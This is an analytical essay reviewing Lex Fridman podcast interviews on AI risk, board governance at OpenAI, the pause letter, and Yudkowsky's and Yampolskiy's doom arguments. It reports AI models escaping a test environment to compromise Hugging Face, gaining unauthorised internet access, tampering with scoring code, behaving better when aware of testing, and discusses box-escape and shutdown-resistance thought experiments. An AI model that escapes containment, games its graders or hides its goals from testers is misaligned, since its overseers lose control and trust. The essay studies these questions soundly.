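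Fridman next asked "What did Ilya see?", referring to a popular meme that Sutskever had seen something inside OpenAI that frightened him. Altman replied that Sutskever had not seen AGI, since nobody had built it, and praised how seriously he took safety. This left open whether something else had worried Sutskever, such as a research result, the pace of work or Altman himself. Fridman did not ask about these. He talked about Sutskever's habit of thinking ten years ahead and asked whether Sutskever was quiet because he was soul-searching. Altman told Fridman to ask Sutskever.

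Fridman said he had heard that Sutskever could be silly, and Altman described Sutskever playing with a puppy at a dinner party. Fridman then moved to wrap up "this whole saga" by asking whether Altman felt good about the structure of the board, and Altman said he did.

The exchange took about three and a half minutes. Fridman may have joked to relax a guest who had just spent 15 minutes on a painful subject, and Altman had good reasons to be careful about a colleague. Even so, Fridman asked the right question but accepted a partial answer. Sutskever left OpenAI two months later and soon co-founded a rival, Safe Superintelligence.

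### A "giant power struggle"

Early in the second interview, Fridman asked Altman whether he had expected some kind of power struggle. Altman said, "The road to AGI should be a giant power struggle," then immediately took back the word "should" and said he expected it to be one. Fridman used the line in the preview that opens the episode but cut the correction, which makes it sound a little as if Altman wanted a struggle. In the conversation, Fridman did not ask who else would be involved, but he suggested that a better board and organisation could calm the struggle, and Altman agreed.

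Altman later gave one example, saying that Musk had wanted total control of OpenAI, or a merger with Tesla, and left when the others refused.

More than an hour and a half into the episode, Fridman came back to the subject. He said that whoever builds AGI first gets a lot of power, and asked whether Altman trusted himself with it. Altman said that no one person should control OpenAI or AGI. He volunteered that the board had the legal right to fire him but that "in practice, it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure. He defended his decision to fight the board, but admitted that it was now harder to look Fridman in the eye and say the board could simply fire him.

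This is the most damaging answer in the two interviews, and it came from a question that any critic would call soft. A year earlier Altman had offered his lack of special voting power as a reassurance, but now he conceded that he could keep his job without it. Fridman thanked him and called the answer powerful. He noted that a leader can "manipulate the masses" into overriding a board, but added, more favorably, that a board shouldn't be too powerful either. He did not ask how the new board could actually exercise its power if it ever wanted to.

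Altman said that no company should make these decisions and that governments needed to set rules, even if critics accused him of seeking regulations that would favour OpenAI. He has since narrowed that position, telling US senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before a company could release a powerful model would be disastrous. OpenAI now says it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop.

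### How Altman ranked loss of control

Fridman then asked whether Altman was afraid of losing control of the AGI itself. "That is not my top worry as I currently see things," Altman said. He had worried about it more in the past and might again. Fridman asked why, and whether Altman could be surprised. Altman said that of course he could, that the problem was very hard, and that OpenAI had great people working on it.

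Fridman suggested to Altman that an AI could not easily "escape the box" and connect to the internet at that time. Altman called such an escape a "theatrical risk", his term for dangers that would make a good film scene and so distract people from slower harms. He said that a group of very smart, well-meaning safety researchers had become fixated on it, arguably without making much progress. He was glad they worked on it but thought their focus had left too little room to discuss other serious risks.

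Fridman next asked why Altman didn't use capital letters in his tweets. They spent more than three and a half minutes on capitalisation, after less than a minute and a half on losing control of AGI. Fridman could have asked what evidence would make loss of control Altman's top concern again.

Altman and Fridman also never settled what they meant by AGI. In 2023 Altman said that GPT-4 was definitely not an AGI, but mostly because he would know one when he saw it. In 2024 he said that people used the word too differently for a date to mean much. He tentatively defined it as a system that significantly increases the rate of scientific discovery. His forecast for the end of the decade was almost certain to come true, since he predicted only "quite capable systems" that people would find remarkable.

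### What OpenAI did next

Many of the people Altman had praised for working on loss of control soon left. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team together with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, the same week Sutskever did. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would spread the work across its research groups. That fits what Altman had told Fridman in March, that safety would increasingly occupy the whole company and not one team. But a company that had downgraded the work might say the same, and Leike's complaint about computing power supports that reading. More safety staff have left in 2026, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, according to Axios. His exit is weaker evidence of a downgrade than Leike's, because Leike gave his reasons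 for leaving.

The risk that Altman had called theatrical became real in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing them and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that runs a site where developers share AI models. The incident makes his remark about fixated researchers look unfair. It does not show that his ranking of the danger was wrong at the time, because it was not a catastrophe and he had only ranked the danger as he saw it in early 2024.

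On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a separate model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety, and the framework had committed it to pausing at the Critical level. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety and alignment.

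The pause is good evidence for Altman's 2023 claim that OpenAI could resist commercial pressure. It caused delays, and OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Its rival Anthropic had said days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Toner, who had voted to fire Altman, called OpenAI's decision a positive sign.

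But the company acted only after its models had broken into another company's systems. It also acknowledged that it had not previously monitored all the training runs in which models used tools. In 2023 Altman had wanted alignment to improve faster than capability. In August 2026 he told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models a second time, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. During that pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become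 more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

Holding back a finished model while competitors release theirs is close to what Altman promised in 2023. His case for early release relied on the public to find faults while the stakes were low, but the public can't find them first when a model is dangerous before release. In this case, OpenAI's staff found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing.

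## Eliezer Yudkowsky's case that AI will kill everyone

Fridman had asked Altman to steelman Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument, but Altman presented little of it. Five days later, on 30 March 2023, Fridman released episode 368, in which Yudkowsky made the argument himself. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable AI from harming people. He has worked on this problem for more than twenty years, and the podcaster Sam Harris, who interviewed him later, credits him with a major role in shaping the public debate.

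An open letter then in the news called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which Yudkowsky thought was too little. The day before the episode, TIME published his essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), which called for shutting down all large clusters of AI chips, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If he could write the law freely, he might exempt systems trained only on biology and never on internet text, but he would drop that exemption if it complicated matters.

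The chapters on alignment and on how AGI may kill people take up about 95 minutes of the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*, which lasts well over three hours, according to its timestamps. Yudkowsky did not present his argument in order, and Fridman's questions often led away from it.

### Why the first critical attempt has to work

Researchers normally solve hard problems after failing at them repeatedly. Yudkowsky gave the example of the founders of AI, who met in 1956 and badly underestimated how long their project would take. Their mistake did no harm, but he said everyone would be dead if everyone's life had depended on that first attempt.

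Yudkowsky thinks lives depend on aligning a superintelligence at the first "critical" attempt, meaning the first with a system that could take over if it tried. Developers can fail with weaker systems as often as they like, but a misaligned system able to defeat humanity would do so, and nobody would survive to correct the design. He made the same argument in a short talk that spring, printed in *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, where he said he expected people could solve the problem with "unlimited time and unlimited retries".

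Fridman objected that people would learn from weaker systems along the way. Yudkowsky agreed that they would learn something but doubted that it would apply to stronger ones. A weak system cannot deceive its developers effectively, so its good behaviour is real evidence about it. Once a system can fake good behaviour, an aligned system and a misaligned one that is biding its time could produce the same test results.

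Fridman also asked whether people would recognise AGI when they saw it. Yudkowsky compared the question to boiling a frog, because gradual change makes borderline cases hard to judge. When Fridman suggested there might be an unmistakable jump, Yudkowsky said he had expected one. He had thought AGI would need another discovery like the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Instead, he said, OpenAI had probably taken much the same design as GPT-3, given it about 20 times the computing power, and produced something on the threshold of general intelligence. "That is not quite how I expected it to play out," he said. A listener transcribed the exchange in *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization* (2023), a discussion on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, and took it to mean that progress looked more like a slow takeoff than Yudkowsky had expected.

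The admission hurts Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster more than his premise. Even steady growth would eventually produce a system that could win a conflict with people. But steady growth should also bring more failures that people survive, and Fridman was right that these have some value.

Yudkowsky also said that GPT-5 might be more clearly a general intelligence, and that companies would find it harder to turn back once they had built it into the economy. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and people still disagreed about whether it was AGI, so progress fit the idea of gradual change better than that of a sudden jump.

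Yudkowsky later defended the premise with examples from spaceflight in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. NASA's Mars Observer cost $813 million and flew for 330 days, then fell silent three days before it was due to enter orbit. A valve had probably leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours, which built up in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers knew a great deal about rockets by 1992, but they could not reach the spacecraft to repair it.

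A commenter on *Irretrievability* parodied the usual reply that Yudkowsky has forgotten people can learn from earlier failures. The example of the lost probe answers that reply, because NASA had learned from earlier failures and still lost it. But the example doesn't show that a failure with AI would be equally beyond repair. NASA lost one spacecraft, and within a few years it had sent another to Mars with several of the same instruments.

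### Why people cannot train AI on answers they cannot judge

Fridman hoped that AI might solve alignment if people cannot do so in time. Yudkowsky replied that the way AI is trained makes this a problem. RLHF and similar methods reward outputs that a person or a program judges to be good. This works in chess, where the result of the game shows which moves were better. But if the judges cannot tell a sound alignment proposal from a merely persuasive one, training rewards persuasion, and a more capable system will be better at finding proposals that fool them. As evidence from his own field, Yudkowsky said that he and Paul Christiano, a more optimistic alignment researcher, had disagreed for years, and observers still struggled to tell whose arguments were better.

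Several listeners on LessWrong thought this was one of his weaker points. One imagined an adviser who wanted only the Wright brothers' approval and might give them half the explanation of how wings produce lift. Half would still help, the listener argued, and the brothers' experiments would show that something was missing. The same listener pointed out that when someone asks for the cube root of 148,877, the only way to earn approval is to answer 53, because anyone can check it. Another thought Yudkowsky was contradicting himself by saying both that checking an answer is easier than finding one and that people could not check these answers.

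Checking an answer can be easier than finding one and still be too hard, so there is no real contradiction. The example of the Wright brothers is a better objection, but they could test a wing and survive if it failed. If an AI gives bad advice on aligning its successor, the decisive test may come when the successor is already too capable to correct. So anyone who rejects the claim about the first critical attempt has much less reason to accept the claim about judging answers.

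Even Yudkowsky thought AI could help with the parts of the problem that people can check. He singled out interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, as research where people can recognise progress and funders should spend more.

### Why good behaviour does not reveal a model's goals

Developers can read every number inside a neural network without learning what the system is trying to do. Yudkowsky said that people knew far more about the structure of human thought than about the workings of GPT models, even though they had complete access to the models. Researchers had found "induction heads", small mechanisms that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, but he said programmers could have built such things by hand decades ago. He guessed that if half of today's physicists switched to studying transformers, they might understand them in 30 or 40 years.

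Developers can judge an AI's goals only by its behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. Yudkowsky's main evidence was evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, yet humans have no built-in desire to spread their genes, and many use contraception. He also described biologists who had expected animals to restrain their own breeding for the good of the group. When experimenters selected for small groups, the animals killed their young instead, especially female young. He concluded that a powerful search for solutions finds whatever works, which may be nothing like what people hoped for.

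The AI researcher Quintin Pope had criticised the comparison with evolution days earlier, in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), a reply to an interview on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless. Evolution changes genomes, which only set up a brain that then learns, whereas AI training adjusts the network directly. The gap between evolution's "goal" and human desires may therefore be weak evidence about how far an AI's goals will differ from what it was trained to do. Pope also objected to treating alignment like computer security, where an attacker searches for any flaw, because a trained model is not an attacker unless training makes it one. These objections would have tested Yudkowsky's argument better than most of Fridman's questions did.

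Late in the conversation, Fridman suggested that language models might take on something deeply human because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Yudkowsky called the writing a mere shadow of humanity. "Don't you think that shadow is a Jungian shadow?" Fridman asked, meaning that it might contain people's hidden depths. Yudkowsky answered that an alien would learn a lot from the data about what people are like inside, but that this would not make it a person. He compared a language model to an alien actress who plays human characters.

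That answer shows that human data need not produce a human mind, but it doesn't show that an alien one is likely. A listener on LessWrong took up the point that Fridman had left, arguing that different mathematical methods for finding the highest point of a function tend to find the same point, so training on human data might well produce something human, even though evolution worked differently. Another replied that such methods usually find only a local peak, and which one depends on where the search starts. If so, two very different minds could predict text about equally well. This exchange addresses the central disagreement more directly than the interview did, though it leaves open how many such minds there are and which ones training tends to produce.

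### The human in the aliens' computer

Yudkowsky wanted listeners to feel what it would be like to face something much more capable than they are. He asked Fridman to imagine being trapped in a box connected to an alien civilisation's internet. Fridman is smarter than the aliens and thinks so fast that they seem almost motionless. He dislikes some of what they do and wants to change their world. Yudkowsky asked him how he would get out and what he would do next.

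He could persuade an alien to release him, but he would have to wait a very long time for each reply. It would be quicker to find a security hole and copy himself onto other machines. By the time the aliens noticed anything, he could have had what felt to him like years to plan. Yudkowsky then reversed the roles, making people the slow aliens and an AI the mind in the box. The thought experiment starts with a person who means well, so the AI does not need to be cruel for this to end badly.

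Fridman kept straying from the thought experiment, often towards what an AI might do to people, and Yudkowsky kept bringing him back. Listeners on LessWrong found this part painful. One remembered switching to the video and seeing Fridman with his head in his hands. Another thought Yudkowsky should have given Fridman several options so that the exchange could reach its conclusion. A third noted that people who don't understand a thought experiment may also not see why they should try to.

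The thought experiment is a good argument that speed and intelligence can defeat a simple container, but weaker evidence that an AI would want to leave. One listener said it relies on an unstated assumption that the two sides are alien to each other. He proposed putting a sped-up John von Neumann, the mathematician, in a box among ordinary humans, and doubted that von Neumann would kill everyone even if he strongly disapproved of factory farming. Another asked why software with no fixed lifespan would be impatient with slow people. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require impatience, because his point about speed was that people would react too late. But the von Neumann objection is fair, and Yudkowsky can answer it only with his separate argument that training produces alien goals.

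The missing step was instrumental convergence, the idea that an agent with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help it reach the goal. That brings it into conflict with people who want the same resources or want to stop it. Yudkowsky mentioned this, and said the hard part of a pause button was building a system that would not resist being paused. One LessWrong listener thought he had not explained the idea well enough for newcomers, who might suppose that an AI needs some special flaw to turn on people.

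### Steelmanning, open research and hope

When Fridman asked Yudkowsky to steelman the case for releasing GPT-4 openly, Yudkowsky said he didn't believe in steelmanning. He approved of describing an opponent's view so accurately that the description could pass for the opponent's own, but he did not want people to improve his position when they restated it. Someone who changes an argument into one they find more reasonable may end up answering a view that nobody holds.

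Fridman said steelmanning meant exactly the charitable understanding that Yudkowsky wanted. He saw it as a form of empathy that included picking out the most powerful points from a long list, such as Yudkowsky's blog post "AGI Ruin". Yudkowsky asked whether Fridman would believe the points he presented, and whether he would bet on them. Fridman replied that when he empathises with a view, part of him believes it. They disagreed mainly about the purpose of steelmanning, which Fridman uses to draw people together, while Yudkowsky wanted to find out who was right.

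Fridman thought that outsiders could study safety better if they could see how AI systems work, at least while the systems were still fairly weak. Days earlier, Fridman had told Altman not to release GPT-4 for anyone to run. Yudkowsky flatly opposed releasing it and said that doing so would use up what time remained. He suggested that OpenAI rename itself "Closed AI" and sell quietly to businesses. He answered the objection that someone else would eventually release such a model by saying that this was no reason to do it first. Yudkowsky addressed the danger of openness, but neither man worked out how much outside researchers would lose without access.

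Fridman brought up hope several times, and Yudkowsky described what it would depend on. He said a massive public outcry might lead governments to shut down the large chip clusters. Society could then spend heavily on interpretability and on a crash programme to make people more intelligent, since enhanced humans would at least start from a human mind. When Fridman asked for advice for young people, Yudkowsky told them not to expect a long life, but also to be ready to help in case he was wrong or the public demanded action.

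### How well the format suited the argument

One listener on LessWrong wrote that Fridman repeatedly changed the subject as Yudkowsky was building towards a crucial point, so Yudkowsky had to start on another. A second listener said Fridman's earlier interviews made this predictable, and advised Yudkowsky to deal with digressions briefly and go straight back to his argument. The episode's chapter on ego lasts nearly six minutes, almost as long as the chapter on evolution, which supplies much of the evidence for Yudkowsky's argument.

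Yudkowsky was partly to blame. Listeners who agreed with him complained that he assumed too much background knowledge. At the end of the interview he said he worried that he "didn't address a whole lot of fundamental questions", according to a listener's appeal, *Why Eliezer should agree to a follow up interview with Lex*. A commenter there thought that none of the analogies were accurate and that the two men had struggled to understand each other.

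The interview's length did let Yudkowsky admit that GPT-4 had surprised him, and it let Fridman test the comparison with aliens. Yudkowsky's short talk has no room for either, though it states the first-attempt problem more clearly. Another LessWrong reader expected the episode to bring more newcomers to the forum than either the Bankless interview or the TIME essay. Fridman gave a little-known and very technical argument a huge audience and let Yudkowsky speak. A host with a list of the premises could have done the same while making sure that each one got an answer.

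Nate Soares, MIRI's president, later came closer to that on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He described AI development as a bit like growing an organism, which may come out with drives that nobody asked for. He said that if developers make such systems far more capable, the systems will rearrange the world for their own purposes, "and we die as a side effect." He then acknowledged that the answer might be too abstract and asked the interviewer which part to go into, which keeps a long conversation focused on the argument.

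### The 2025 book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares set out the whole case in order in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone will die, and they call for an international halt.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book relies on parables and analogies instead of offering a theory that evidence could contradict. If good behaviour from current models is dismissed because the models are still weak, while odd behaviour is treated as a warning, no observation could count against the theory. A LessWrong commenter had made a similar complaint about the podcast in 2023, saying that Yudkowsky's position could not be falsified in his lifetime.

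Barnett and colleagues run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, so they have an obvious interest in the answer, and they open by noting that critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world. Their objection is still serious. It works best against the final step, the claim that everyone dies, because nobody would survive a test that confirmed it. The earlier steps are claims about how training works and what models do, and researchers can test many of those.

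The computer scientist Cal Newport responded to Yudkowsky's appearance on Ezra Klein's podcast in *The Case Against Superintelligence* (2025). He argued that Yudkowsky assumes superintelligence and reasons about its consequences without showing how anyone would build it. He also thinks that people mistake the unpredictable output of a text generator for intention. The first point is a fair criticism of the 2023 interview, where Yudkowsky said little about how superintelligence would be developed, but it has become weaker as models have improved. The second matters less than it seems, because a system that breaks into a computer does the same damage whether or not it has intentions in a human sense.

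### Which premises recent evidence bears on

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was part of what Yudkowsky had asked Fridman to imagine. It strongly supports his view that containers fail against capable software. But people noticed and OpenAI changed its practices, which is the kind of learning Fridman had hoped for. The incident did not test Yudkowsky's claim about the first critical attempt, because the models involved could not have defeated humanity.

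The claim about judging answers has more direct evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sometimes tampered with the code that scored or timed its work when it could have done the task instead. The model had found a flaw in the code judging it, as Yudkowsky said a capable system would. METR caught the tampering, so its own judgment was still good enough in this case.

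Evidence on hidden goals is harder to interpret. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that looks for deception in AI, reported that special training had cut o3's covert rule-breaking in their tests from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself improved behaviour. Some of the gain may therefore disappear outside tests.

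Yudkowsky has pointed to chatbots that encourage users' delusions. In interview remarks quoted in *Foyle's Shortform*, he describes a chatbot that tells a sleepless user to ignore a friend's advice to rest. He says that the chatbot seems, to an observer, to defend the state it has produced, "the way that a thermostat will keep the room a particular temperature". He concedes that nobody knows whether this is a real internal preference. The example illustrates his point that developers cannot read a model's goals, but it is weak evidence that the goals are alien.

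A commenter on *Interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky on Rationality* argued that current models had proved easy to align and that this should have changed Yudkowsky's mind. It should have shifted his view somewhat, since most people who use a chatbot get ordinary help from it, and a model trained on human text could have turned out much stranger. But "easy" is too strong, given the misalignment that Altman has acknowledged in OpenAI's unreleased models.

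## Max Tegmark and Roman Yampolskiy on pausing and controlling AI

Max Tegmark organised the Future of Life Institute open letter that Yudkowsky thought too weak, and he returned to the podcast in April 2023 to defend it (episode 371). In June 2024 Fridman interviewed Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville and the author of *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (episode 431). Both guests think developers are on course to lose control of AI. Tegmark asked for more time because he was confident that people could make powerful AI safe if they went more slowly, while Yampolskiy thinks no amount of time will be enough.

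### What the pause letter asked for

In its March 2023 letter, the institute asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the labs did not act quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to The Guardian (2023).

The episode has a chapter of about 25 minutes on the letter, according to timestamps on the podcast listing VoiceRank. Tegmark told Fridman that labs could use the six months to coordinate on safety while society adapted its rules and incentives. In a clip from the episode, *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, he says AI had advanced faster than many people expected, while policy and technical safety research had gone more slowly. Much of that research had relied on language models falling short of AGI, so that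 developers would need a more understandable kind of system, perhaps one that could prove itself safe.

That makes six months look short. Labs might agree on common tests in that time, but they could hardly rebuild a field that had prepared for the wrong kind of system. The letter is easier to defend as a trial of whether labs could stop together.

### Why Tegmark thought no company could stop alone

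Tegmark told Fridman that the heads of the leading labs were idealists caught in a race by competitive pressure, which is known as the Moloch problem, and that shareholders could replace any executive who slowed down alone, according to a summary of the episode. He argued that public pressure on the whole industry would let all the labs stop without any of them falling behind.

The usual objection to a pause was that China would continue the research. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google that year to warn about AI, opposed the pause for this reason, Fortune (2023) reported. Tegmark answered that the Chinese government also feared losing control, and that everyone would suffer if anyone did. He pointed out that biologists had held back from risky genetic work in the 1970s, and that China had jailed a scientist who crossed a similar line. The precedent is encouraging,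 but AI labs would give up far more money than those biologists did.

Fridman countered with Altman's case for releasing weak models often, learning from them and halting at the first signs of human-level intelligence. Tegmark replied that safety researchers had long warned developers against teaching AI to write code, connecting it to the internet, and teaching it to manipulate people. "Oops, we've done that," he said of the first. This was a good answer because Altman's plan depends on developers stopping at a warning sign, and they had already passed several.

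Tegmark also asked Fridman to imagine Neanderthals using biotechnology to create *Homo sapiens*. An elder worries, but the others point out that the babies are harmless. Tegmark compared GPT-4 to the babies and said it was not what frightened him. The parable illustrates why a harmless model is weak evidence that its successors will be harmless, though it assumes that they will compete with their makers.

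OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 are a partial exception to Tegmark's claim, since the company stopped some of its training without waiting for an agreement. But both were short and followed trouble with its own models. The trouble before the second pause involved internet access, which was on Tegmark's list.

### What came of the letter

The labs did not pause. According to Fortune, Musk said in June 2023 that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but had wanted to say for the record that they should. His own AI company had released Grok by November.

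Tegmark told The Guardian in September that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies either. He said in Semafor's *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* that his main aim was to make people feel safe asking whether to slow down. In AIPressRoom's *Six months on from the “pause” letter*, he said that researchers and executives had kept quiet about their fears because they expected ridicule. He gave these explanations after the six months had passed. In April, he had described to Fridman how public pressure could make a pause work, though he may have called for a pause without expecting one.

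The letter did better at that softer aim. In May 2023 Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In November the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also alarmed people, so it is unclear how much the letter contributed.

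In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a stronger statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. This replaced a deadline with conditions, as Yampolskiy had recommended to Fridman the year before.

### Yampolskiy's "perpetual safety machine"

Fridman released his interview with Yampolskiy on 2 June 2024 (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Roman Yampolskiy*, 2024). The p(doom) of 99.99% that people associate with it comes from Fridman's introduction, where he said that engineers building the leading systems usually put the figure at 1% to 20%, while Yampolskiy put it at 99.99% "and many more nines".

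In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman then asked for the probability directly and, when Yampolskiy asked about the timeframe, chose the next hundred years. Yampolskiy gave no number. He compared controlling superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considered as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He said developers might keep GPT-5, GPT-6 and GPT-7 safe, but the systems would go on improving, modifying themselves and interacting with malicious people. He added that humanity would get no second chance, unlike someone who can change a password after being hacked.

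Yudkowsky argues that the first critical attempt has to succeed. Yampolskiy adds that the success then has to last as long as the system exists, saying, "We need to be a hundred percent indefinitely."

Yampolskiy had once proposed using mathematical proof to verify that AI is safe, but concluded in later work that it would never reach 100% certainty. Programmers can prove things about small, fixed programs, but he said nobody knows how to do the same for software that keeps rewriting itself, or for facts about the physical world and the people in it. The software that checks a proof also needs checking, and so does whatever checks that software.

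Fridman read from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a paper that Tegmark wrote with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, and asked, "Where does this paper fall short to you?" Yampolskiy called it wonderful research that could reach 99.9% and then get closer to 100%. But if a system made a billion decisions a second for a hundred years, he said, one of them would eventually go wrong.

That comes to about 3 × 10^18 decisions. If failures are independent, keeping the chance of even one failure below 1% would require a failure rate of about three in a sextillion (10^21) per decision, which no engineer could promise. But most wrong decisions do little harm, and people or other software can correct many of them, so a system can have bugs without causing a catastrophe. Yampolskiy switched between requiring no bugs and requiring no catastrophes without justifying the switch.

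### The arithmetic of "forever"

A small risk becomes large if people take it often enough. If the chance of catastrophe is p every year, the chance of avoiding it is 1 − p for one year and (1 − p)^n for n years, so the risk over the whole period is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
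| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | 99.4% |
| 8.8% | 60.2% | 99.0% | 99.99% |

A p(doom) of 99.99% over a century implies a yearly risk of about 8.8%. The top of the range Fridman gave for engineers, 20%, implies only about 0.2% a year, assuming they also meant a century. Yampolskiy and those engineers therefore disagree by a factor of about 40 on the yearly risk. That is a large gap, but it is easier to discuss than one between 20% and near-certainty.

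The formula assumes that the risk never changes, and near-certainty depends heavily on that assumption. If the risk instead starts at 5% and falls by a tenth of its value each year as people learn, the total is about 40%, whether over a century or over all time. Yampolskiy's impossibility arguments imply that the risk never reaches zero, but near-certain doom requires the stronger claim that the risk doesn't shrink fast enough for the total to level off.

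A single yearly figure also hides uncertainty about how well control works. Someone might think control is equally likely to work perfectly or to have a 5% chance of failing each year. Their risk over a century is then half of 99.4%, or about 50%. Putting their average yearly risk of 2.5% into the formula gives 92% instead. The formula uses the same risk every year, although a long run of safe years should make people more confident that control works.

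Yampolskiy told Fridman that a superintelligence might behave well for a decade while it gathered resources, so years without harm would prove little. He also expects the risk to rise as systems improve. Either claim could be true, but his case then rests on claims about how AI will behave and depends much less on the word "forever".

### Extinction, suffering and loss of meaning

Yampolskiy named three kinds of harm. Existential risk, or X-risk, means that everyone dies. Suffering risk, or S-risk, means that people live on but wish they were dead. Ikigai risk, or I-risk, named after a Japanese word for what makes life worth living, means that people lose their purpose because machines do everything better. He also raised the possibility that people stay alive and safe but decide nothing, like animals in a zoo.

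On I-risk, Fridman pointed out that people still enjoy chess although computers play it far better. Yampolskiy agreed that games were an option, and described his own proposal to give each person a private virtual universe. An AI would then have to satisfy only one person at a time, so eight billion people would not have to agree on their values. The proposal does not solve the problem of control, because the system running the universes would still have to be safe.

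Yampolskiy's example of S-risk was a malicious person using AI to torture everyone for as long as possible, which could be indefinitely if ageing had been cured. Fridman doubted that anyone in history had tried to maximise suffering, since people who do great evil usually think they are doing good. Yampolskiy replied that some people lack empathy and some attackers try to kill as many people as they can. His reply supports a fear of mass killing more than a fear of endless torture.

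When Fridman asked how AI might kill people, Yampolskiy said a superintelligence would find methods nobody could foresee, just as squirrels could never imagine how humans might kill them. That is a reasonable answer about methods, but if nobody can predict what a superintelligence will do, it is hard to be 99.99% sure that it will destroy civilisation. Yampolskiy needed a separate reason to think that most outcomes are fatal. The closest he came to giving one was saying that technologically advanced civilisations had committed genocide against weaker ones "every single time". Fridman objected that Genghis Khan had let people join him, and Yampolskiy asked in reply what humans could contribute to a superintelligence.

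### The demand for examples of real harm

Fridman's most persistent objection was that the danger was hypothetical. "I haven't seen any illustration of significant damage done by intelligent AI systems," he said. He expected a dramatic but survivable accident to alert everyone to the danger, after which regulators and engineers would know what to defend against.

Yampolskiy said he had collected AI accidents for years and found that the damage always matched what the system could do. A program that plays noughts and crosses loses a game, and a spell checker misspells a word. Weak systems therefore cannot provide the example Fridman wanted. Yampolskiy also argued that accidents work like vaccines. If AI killed 12 people, the public would notice that everyone else was still alive, compare the number with deaths from smoking, and carry on.

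Fridman returned to the point almost 20 minutes later. Without clear examples, he said, "it's unclear what you're defending against." Yampolskiy asked why researchers who had made almost no progress so far would do better when the danger was closer.

The Hugging Face break-in has since partly supported both men's predictions. OpenAI responded much as Fridman had predicted, but the industry carried on, as Yampolskiy had predicted, and OpenAI itself resumed training within weeks. Nobody died, so the vaccine theory has not had a severe test.

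### Fridman's appeal to gradual learning

Fridman also argued that people would see the danger coming. He could not imagine a leap from a system that helps write emails to one that destroys civilisation, and thought developers would learn from each model roughly what to expect from the next.

Yampolskiy replied that developers learn what a model can do only after training it. He imagined a nine-month training run that produces a superintelligence after two months, so that testing would begin seven months too late. Tests can catch a system that lies, he said, but cannot rule out one that behaves well because it knows people are watching.

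Fridman then asked whether a system's hidden abilities could be "orders of magnitude greater" than its visible ones. GPT-4 seemed very controllable to him, and an undiscovered talent for Chinese poetry would not change that. Yampolskiy said testers can look only for abilities they know about, and compared GPT-4 to a savant who can multiply 20-digit numbers, a skill nobody would discover without asking. The comparison shows that hidden abilities can exist, but not that one could be large enough to make a controllable system uncontrollable, which was Fridman's question.

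Fridman was less convincing on agency. He doubted that companies were trying to build systems that act on their own, and said current methods did not seem to support such systems. Two years later, companies were selling AI agents, and models had broken out of a test environment. He had meant a stronger form of agency, in which a system deceives everybody about its decisions, but he had also treated the weaker form as distant.

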